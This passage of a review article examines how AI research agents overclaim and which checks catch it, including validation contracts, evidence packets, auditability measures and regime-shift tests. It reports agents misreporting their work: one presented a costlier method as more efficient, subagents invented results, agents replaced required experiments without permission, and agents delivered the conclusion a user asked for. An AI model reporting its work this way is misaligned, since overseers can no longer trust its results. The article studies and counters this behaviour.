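Four of the ten unverifiable records concerned conclusions that the other systems drew from experiments. The reviewers found the missing results and judged all four conclusions supported. The sample is small and selected, but it is a warning against treating a missing record as a sign of overclaiming. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give the same warning about numbers their checker can't trace.

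One of the labels that the reviewers kept does involve a clear overclaim by XCIENTIST. The agent wrote that a technique called adaptive loss balancing consistently made training more stable. Its records contained final errors and training curves but no measure or comparison of stability. A lower final error doesn't show that training was steadier, so the claim went beyond the evidence even though the error values were genuine. The first audit's counts include no such mismatch for XCIENTIST's work on heat equations, so this one probably came from the second review.

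### Who gets credit for the gain?

XCIENTIST's memory system shows how an agent can credit one component with a whole system's success. The memory system stores short notes linked to their source passages. For each question, it fills a fixed set of slots with notes that directly support an answer, give its timing, or conflict with it. Its answers had an F1 score of 0.391, compared with 0.306 for an existing system called A-Mem, and it used 64.2% less text per query on average.

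Those results support the claim "The complete system gave better answers using less text." They don't support "Slotted retrieval raised F1 from 0.306 to 0.391". Both numbers are real and come from the right experiment, but the system has four main components, including one that labels the notes and one that limits duplicates, and XCIENTIST lacked comparable ablations for some of them.

Wang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the complete system. But the title of the agent's report begins "Training-Free Slotted Evidence Retrieval", which could lead readers to credit the slots. In a separate planning run, XCIENTIST had noted that extra slotted reranking showed "weak or negative marginal value" in earlier component tests. An automatic check compared the report's numbers, settings and component names with the files. These were all correct, so the check found no substantive mismatch.

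Switching a component off to test whether it matters can also mislead if the agent does it badly. In its work on heat equations, XCIENTIST called one part of its network essential because disabling it had ruined the results. But the agent had only skipped that part's training, so the part still fed its output, from random or frozen settings, into the final answer. The test had also changed a later stage. An untrained part can spoil an answer even if the system would work well without it. The auditors marked the claim as drifted, and the human reviewers agreed.

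### Validation contracts

XCIENTIST tries to prevent unsupported claims by specifying the required evidence before each stage of an experiment. A validation contract lists the stage's inputs, the changes an agent may make, the files it must produce and the checks those files must pass. One agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects the resulting files. A written progress summary alone isn't enough for the work to advance.

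For claims about components, the contract requires the agent to ablate every component using switches built into the code. If an ablation is missing or invalid, the study cannot count as fully validated, and the agent may have to restrict its conclusion to the complete system.

Contracts can limit claims about scope as well as claims about cause. Across three heat-equation benchmarks, the average rank of XCIENTIST's design improved from 6.33 in the first version to 2.33 in the sixth. But on the two-dimensional benchmark, the final version had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.007 for an existing method and 0.107 for one of XCIENTIST's earlier versions. Wang and colleagues therefore claim an advantage on only the other two benchmarks.

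A contract can ensure that a test exists, but someone still has to interpret the result. In the traffic study, removing one component changed the average error by 0.0019, which Wang and colleagues treat as little evidence of a benefit. Removing its replacement raised the error by 0.0042, which they count in the replacement's favor. The replacement also helped when data were missing, so keeping it may well have been right. But their table of forecasting results doesn't show the variation between runs, so either change in error may be due to chance.

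The audit also does not show that contracts reduce overclaiming. XCIENTIST differs from the other systems in several ways, and Wang and colleagues did not compare runs of it with and without contracts. They say that separating the effects would require changing individual parts of the system and running it repeatedly.

Other systems add checks after the experiments. *ARIS* (2026) labels each claim supported, partially supported or invalidated, and does not mark a claim as fully supported if its experiment failed an integrity check. It later checks the manuscript for problems such as overclaimed scope and reporting only the best random seed. It recommends a reviewer from a different model family than the agent that did the work. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, which inspects and runs an agent's code to see whether it matches the paper, but leaves finer checks of individual claims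 to future work.

### AutoPaper's evidence packets

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoPaper, a part of the BLAZE research system that controls what an agent may write. Before drafting, AutoPaper turns logs, results, citations and review comments into "evidence packets". Each packet records a candidate claim, its scope, the evidence for it and how strong that evidence is. AutoPaper then runs a series of checks to determine whether the claim may enter the paper as written, needs weakening, or should stay out until more work is done.

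For the claim "The gain comes from A's memory module", the packet would contain the six scores and show that A was not tested without the module. AutoPaper should then weaken the sentence to something like "A's average was higher than B's in three runs". The scope field is meant to stop an agent from reusing evidence for one claim to support a stronger one. The system also separates exploratory results from those that followed the agreed plan and those that have been replicated.

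This is more detailed than a contract for a whole experiment, because it links the wording of each claim to particular evidence. It still depends on the checks catching wording that is too strong, which was difficult in earlier experiments. Yao and colleagues report case studies of their system but say these don't establish general improvements in reliability, efficiency or quality. They also plan a randomized study with 50 students to test whether AI feedback helps people find major problems in research, but this would not directly show whether evidence packets prevent overclaims.

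### Measuring how easy a claim is to audit

A log of an agent's actions may not be enough to explain its conclusions, as a case involving Sakana's AI Scientist shows. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case from an evaluation by Beel and colleagues. The agent set out to reduce the resources needed for training while preserving accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The agent still reported "improved training efficiency", using accuracy as its main evidence. The logs recorded the extra computation and time but not why the agent had treated the result as a success, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its reasoning by hand.

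Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, with four measures.

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | The share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | The share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | The share of real conflicts in the evidence that the agent reports |
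| Audit effort | The average time an expert needs to check a claim |

Soundness and contradiction transparency matter most for detecting overclaiming. If the measures also covered an agent's experimental results, the efficiency claim could have perfect coverage, because every number comes from a real run. But it should fail on soundness, because higher accuracy doesn't imply greater efficiency, and on contradiction transparency, because the result conflicted with the agent's goal and the agent presented it as a success.

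The soundness measure considers each source separately, but a conclusion often needs several results together, as in Dycke and Gurevych's model of research logic. A well-supported conclusion could therefore fail on every source-conclusion pair because no single result establishes it. Contradiction transparency, the share of real conflicts that the agent reported, can't be calculated until someone has found all of those conflicts.

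Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a constructed example about language models that look up documents before answering. Coverage is 0.33, soundness 0.25 and transparency 0 when the agent keeps no record of its reasoning, and all three rise to 1 when it records how it used each source. These numbers are not experimental results, and the paper does not apply the standard to a real agent's output. Of the three designs, only XCIENTIST has been compared claim by claim with other agents.

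### Do agents change their minds?

These tools would have less to correct if agents used their own results when drawing conclusions. The largest study of whether they do, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), found discouraging results for older models. It ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks involved following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, and others required working out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution.

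The analysis of reasoning used a sample of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and then linked related steps. On 25 of these runs, two people agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels, and people agreed with the model on 95.7%.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
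| The agent stated a hypothesis without a test designed for it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all the sampled runs, including any in which the agent had nothing to revise because its first hypothesis was right. Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82%), where they did best, and less often in the tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Some of the unused results may have been routine output that called for no response.

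The pattern is still worrying, because an agent that ignores a result while working could easily leave it out of its conclusion, and a correct final answer would hide the fault. Ríos-García and colleagues scored answers and reasoning, not the wording of papers, so their study suggests a possible cause of overclaiming but does not measure how often it happens. Their title also generalizes about "AI scientists" from three models that are well behind those of late 2026.

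### Two agents that gave up their best claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw agents respond to evidence more readily. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the input to a model for tabular data. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work.

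Both agents began with attractive hypotheses and dropped them when the experiments didn't support them. In the persona study, the agent had planned to report that traits would transfer to behaviors it had not trained, but an early test showed no effect. In the other study, a new experiment seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the code and logs and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more appealing. Before the study, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or try analyses until one worked.

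Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. It had instructions to double-check their work, so a system without those instructions may not catch such errors.

The tabular-data agent still overclaimed a negative result. After several attempts failed, it argued that no detector based on the model's internal signals could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. The agent had tried only a handful of signals. Its own AI reviewer had made the same objection, writing that failure with "six hand-designed statistics" did not establish that there was no advantage.

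The conclusion is much broader than the evidence, but a tool that looks only for excessive enthusiasm would miss this because the conclusion sounds modest and admits failure. A tool that checks scope could catch it by comparing the six statistics with the claim about all possible signals. It would also have to look past the caveats, since both agents answered criticism mainly by narrowing claims and adding qualifications. The expert who reviewed the persona paper found it so heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

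Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data study with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. The tests covered only two research questions, and the agents knew that someone would grade their papers, so the results can't show how often agents overclaim in ordinary use.

The persona study also shows the limits of checking an agent's claims against its existing records. The agent had settled on a new headline claim about its method, then tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the claim. An audit before that test could have compared the claim only with the experiments the agent had already run.

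## When does exposing an overclaim take a new test?

Suppose a team writes "Every run of method A beat every run of method B". The team's results table shows that this is false, because B's third run scored 72 and A's first run scored 71. The team also writes "The gain comes from A's memory module". Nothing in the table contradicts this claim, but the team never tested A without the module. The missing ablation is enough to show that the team overclaimed, but someone would have to run it to find out whether the claim is false.

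One paper can contain both kinds of overclaim. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims against its text, the literature and its code, and runs the code where it can. The case study is of a paper that presents a method for generating 3D city scenes from written instructions and credits most of the image quality to one module, a language model for urban scenes. Anyone could have caught this overclaim by reading the paper's own ablation, in which removing that module worsened the error score by 4.49 points, while removing texture enhancement worsened it by 15.38.

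The paper also claims that the written instructions control the result. When FactReview ran the same scene with "university campus" and then "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times, which none of the reported scores could have revealed.

### Muons, electrons and one detector

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied agents that gave correct answers but wrong explanations. In each of 28 episodes, a coding agent had a simulator of a single light detector buried in ice. A simulated muon or electron passes 10 to 25 metres away and gives off light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agent had to find out whether arrival times can distinguish the two particles.

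They can. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the light from the stretch of track aimed at the detector arrives in a sharp burst. A few late photons follow, partly from electrons that the muon knocks loose. An electron instead starts a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (ns). A good measure is therefore the share of photons that arrive soon after the first one:

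f_early(W) = (photons within W ns of the first) / (all photons in the event)

With W set to 1 ns, the share at 10 metres is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The standard deviation of the arrival times, σ, is a weaker alternative because it is nearly equal for the two particles at 10 metres, although it is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres, by about 2 to 4 ns.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model, with five episodes for each of four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had one episode per prompt.

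| Prompt | What the agent received | Cases, Opus 4.6 | Cases, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | Five required steps, including a section on "What could be wrong" | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for f_early and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Background with one partly true claim and one false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

Eulig coded an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions. First, the agent's result held when Eulig reran its method on its data, at the distances it had presented as evidence. Second, the agent defended its measure with physics that its data contradicted, or with a general claim that rested on only one or two distances. Opus 4.6 had 4 such episodes out of 20, and the Gemini models had 3 out of 8.

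Prompt B produced zero cases partly because an agent had to offer an explanation to count as one. Four of those five Opus agents gave up on timing, three to count photons and one to use a statistical classifier. The required steps may therefore have led to fewer explanations rather than better ones.

Eulig did the coding alone, on one kind of task, with models that are no longer the best available. The study shows that the failure occurs, but Eulig does not claim to know how often.

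### Episode 19

In episode 19, the agent checked its data and rightly rejected the claim in prompt D that electrons have the higher early fraction, as did the other four Opus agents with that prompt. It then chose σ as its main measure, arguing that muons emit light from many points along their track and that this geometry produces a "10–15 ns intrinsic arrival-time spread".

At 10 metres, the agent's own data gave a spread (σ) of 6.73 ns for muons, about a third below the bottom of the claimed range, and 6.52 ns for electrons. So σ barely differed between the particles at the distance where, according to Eulig, the geometric explanation predicts the largest gap. The agent had also dismissed the early fraction, claiming that the direction of the difference between particles was unreliable, but its own table showed a higher early fraction for muons at all three distances (0.365 against 0.170,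 0.365 against 0.200, and 0.363 against 0.338).

The claimed range has some basis. The muon spread averaged 11.4 ns at 25 metres across all the episodes that computed it. The agent seems to have taken a pattern from longer distances and stated it as a general property of muons. Its explanation is doubtful even at those distances. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the spread at 25 metres fell to 5.0 ns, so much of the width comes from a few late photons rather than from the geometry of the track.

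### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a four-step check for explanations like this one:

1. Extract the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Derive a directional prediction from it for a nearby setting that the agent did not use to support the claim.
3. Look up the data for that setting, or run one more simulation.
4. Compare the two. If the prediction fails, a person should review the claim before anyone accepts it.

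The check works on Gemini 2.5 Flash's episode with prompt B. The agent argued that electrons should have the larger σ at every distance because electron showers spread their light more widely. Electrons did have the larger σ at 10 metres (5.68 ns against 4.73 ns), but muons had the larger σ at 20 metres (10.25 ns against 9.10 ns) and 25 metres (8.84 ns against 6.61 ns).

Episode 19 is less clear-cut because the verdict depends on which prediction the checker derives, and Eulig's steps don't determine which one. The prediction "muons will have a spread of at least 10 ns" fails at 10 metres, but "muons will have a larger spread than electrons" passes, because 6.73 is more than 6.52.

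The verdict can also depend on chance. Each simulation had only 50 events, and at 25 metres σ was larger for electrons in 5 of 26 runs, although muons have the larger σ when the runs are pooled. One of the seven flagged cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompt D, is due to such a reversal. Even f_early differed in the wrong direction in 11 of 26 runs at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive per event, so a checker who tested the correct explanation there with a single run would often have flagged it. The extra simulation in step 3 therefore needs to be large enough to distinguish a failed prediction from noise.

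### The companion recomputation

The three cases under prompt A needed a different check. Those agents measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst.

But the length of that window depends on when the last photon arrives. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a very late one. Suppose nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 20 ns, but one arrives at 100 ns. The first quarter of the range is then 25 ns long and contains almost all of them, even if the event had no sharp burst.

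Eulig recomputed the early fraction on the same events with a fixed 1 ns window, and the order reversed, to 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. This companion check works only if someone already knows that the early fraction is a sound measure, so it suits replications and benchmarks. The regime-shift check needs only the agent's claim and trustworthy data at the new setting.

The coding of these three cases also depends on how one reads the agents' words. One agent wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", which was true of the fraction it had computed. Eulig counts the sentence as false because a measure for identifying particles should describe the physics of the arrival times. That standard is reasonable, but another coder might have called the sentence badly defined.

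The two checks flagged all seven cases, four with the regime-shift check and three with the recomputation. Eulig designed the checks after coding the episodes, so their success here is weak evidence of how they would do on new episodes. Passing a check doesn't confirm an explanation either. Episode 19's track-geometry explanation is wrong, even though it correctly predicts a larger σ for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

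The checks needed only existing data, so the agents' own results contradicted all seven overclaims, although in three cases the contradiction appeared only after a new calculation. The regime-shift check has not been tested on a claim that needs new data.

### Is a correct answer enough?

Good results on held-out data are enough for many purposes. If a classifier will face the same kind of data that its developers tested it on, those results justify using it, whatever anyone believes about why it works, and checking the explanation would only add work. Eulig accepts this argument for such settings but replies that scientific claims usually extend to conditions that nobody has tested. For example, the agents' flawed early fraction would pass a held-out test at 10 metres and then stop working at 25 metres.

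The reply is convincing when a write-up makes a general claim or offers a reason. It is less convincing against a claim like "This measure separated the particles at 10 metres", which can be true without an explanation. The agents with prompt A had limited their claims about where their measures would work, but they made the mistake of adding a reason they had not checked.

A correct answer can also hide the fact that an agent didn't use its data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited the files for 18 questions about single-cell biology. In one version they removed the evidence for the right answer, and in another they changed it to support a different answer. They then ran the same agents on every version. In one run they had deleted the gene PECAM1. The agent noticed that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left".

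The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. Only 41% of their answers were right and responded properly to both edits. A reviewer with the full record of one run can't reliably tell whether an answer would respond properly, because two agents could do identical work on the original files and behave differently on altered ones. In Bleuze's terms, "our analysis shows that PECAM1 marks these cells" can be an overclaim even if the claim is true.

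The 41% is not a rate of overclaiming, though, because the questions pushed agents to pick an answer. Zhang and Li found that adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit agents earned for the original answer once the evidence was gone.

### The falsification-first proposal

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that attempts to break a claim should become routine. They contrast data analysis with coding, where an agent can run each program against tests and eliminate the bad ones. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset can keep changing the sample, the model or the statistical test, and each change may yield another plausible story. Only new experiments can rule out most of those stories.

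Agents have made such analyses very easy to produce. Fa and Culjak argue that agents have made attempts at refutation just as easy, so authors no longer have a good excuse for leaving them out. They propose that every non-experimental claim produced with an agent's help should come with evidence that someone tried to refute it. Journals could require a runnable analysis package, and reviewers could run their own agents on it. An agent's output should count as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion, until an experiment confirms it.

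In a demonstration of the danger, two agents received the same US health survey. Agent A was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B for evidence of no association. Both agents produced the evidence they were asked for.

| | Reported change in depression score | Change per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval per 10 nmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
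| Agent A | −0.045 per 10 nmol/L | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.0005 per 1 nmol/L | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Fa and Culjak overclaim when they call the two conclusions conflicting, and showing this takes no new test. The agents used different units, and multiplying by ten puts their results on the same scale. B's interval then contains A's estimate. B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small association that A found. The example still shows that an agent can deliver the conclusion a user asks for.

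### What the tests cost

The argument about cost holds best for reanalysis. Eulig's checks needed at most one more simulation or calculation. FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and the total averaged $14.40 for papers where it completed an experiment. That second average leaves out the expensive cases, because the system retrains a model only if the claim is central and the training fits the budget.

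FactReview often can't run anything useful. Of 28 papers with code, it completed at least one experiment for 14 and got valid evidence about a claim for only 8. Missing data, model weights or other resources affected 11 of the papers. Without the runs, FactReview marked 8.0% of problematic claims as supported, compared with 6.5% with them, so it avoided most of these errors by reading the paper, the code and the literature. Requiring runnable packages would help, but current practice falls well short of that. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% release code but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces.

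An agent can design a physical experiment, such as a vitamin D trial, for almost nothing, but somebody has to recruit the patients. If a supplement raises vitamin D by 40 nmol/L, A's association is entirely causal, and depression scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected benefit would be 0.18 points. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that benefit would need nearly 8,000 people in each group. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to close the gap between designing experiments and running them, which may happen much sooner for cell cultures than for patients.

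### Who chooses the tests

An agent that is defending its own claim is a poor choice to test it. Lee and colleagues found that agents replaced required experiments with fewer or easier ones without permission. An agent may also find the right objection and argue it away. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent announced that it had refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. It asked whether its data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed the idea on irrelevant grounds, even though an earlier version of the data had allowed 100% accuracy.

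Telling agents to look for counterexamples helps some of them. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), models had to guess a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing triples to test, and they tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess. According to the abstract, prompts that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised the success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for only the six models that reasoned at length before answering. Across all eleven models in the results table, the averages are about 32% and 39%.

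The newer models tested in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) also differed widely. When a user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in a document search fell by 42 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing documents.

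Fa and Culjak's main evidence that automated falsification already works is POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built to test hypotheses on existing datasets. One agent designs a statistical test, another runs it, and the system converts the p-value into an "e-value", a score for evidence that it can multiply across tests:

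e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published example fits κ = ½. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal, the first test gave p = 1, so e = 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, so e ≈ 5.33, which brought the running product to 2.67. After four rounds the product was 30.78. POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 when the false-positive rate α is 10%. On such tasks, POPPER had error rates similar to those of nine experts and was 9.7 times faster.

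But POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis that the gene has no effect. A test that finds nothing halves the running product, and the agent moves on to another test. The system can leave a hypothesis unvalidated, but it never declares one refuted. It protects well against lucky findings but falls short of the active search for weaknesses that Fa and Culjak want.

POPPER also depends on the choice of tests. Without a filter that rejected irrelevant tests, its false-positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8% to 34%. Fa and Culjak object that POPPER only reanalyses old data.

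For machine learning papers, independent people still seem to choose ablations well. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) asked models to propose ablations and compared the proposals with those that authors had run or reviewers had requested. The best model found 45% of them. When predicting the authors' ablations for ten papers, PhD students had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. In a separate sample of 50 papers, authors accepted their reviewers' suggested ablations in 41. So a reviewer who asks the invented team to remove the memory module is making the kind of request that authors usually accept.

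### When nobody can get new data

Some tests are impossible, unaffordable or unethical, and others need unreleased files. *Beyond the Text* describes a reviewing agent that can request further experiments until its budget runs out. Eulig suggests testing an explanation against known limiting cases when no nearby setting is available. This can expose a wrong explanation if the field has such cases.

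Otherwise the checker has to report that the question is open. Yue and colleagues separate "Flawed" claims, which no reasonable reply from the authors could justify, from "Questioned" ones, which a reply might settle. They label a claim "Unverified" when there is too little evidence to judge it, and list what is missing. In the 60 papers whose claims they catalogued fully, annotators labeled 1,900 of 7,300 claims (26%) "Unverified".

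Labels can blur the difference between an untested claim and a false one. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for peer review that starts from the code, uses the example claim that a method "generalizes to real-world 5G deployments" and marks it "Unsupported" because it came with no deployment data. "Not tested" would be clearer, since a reader could take "Unsupported" to mean that the method fails in the field, when there is no sign that anyone has tried it there.

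Fa and Culjak's rule that agents' unconfirmed outputs are only hypotheses can instead understate what observational data show. "People with more vitamin D had slightly lower depression scores in this survey" describes the survey, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. "Raising vitamin D reduces depression" is still a hypothesis on A's evidence, as it would be if a person had done the analysis.
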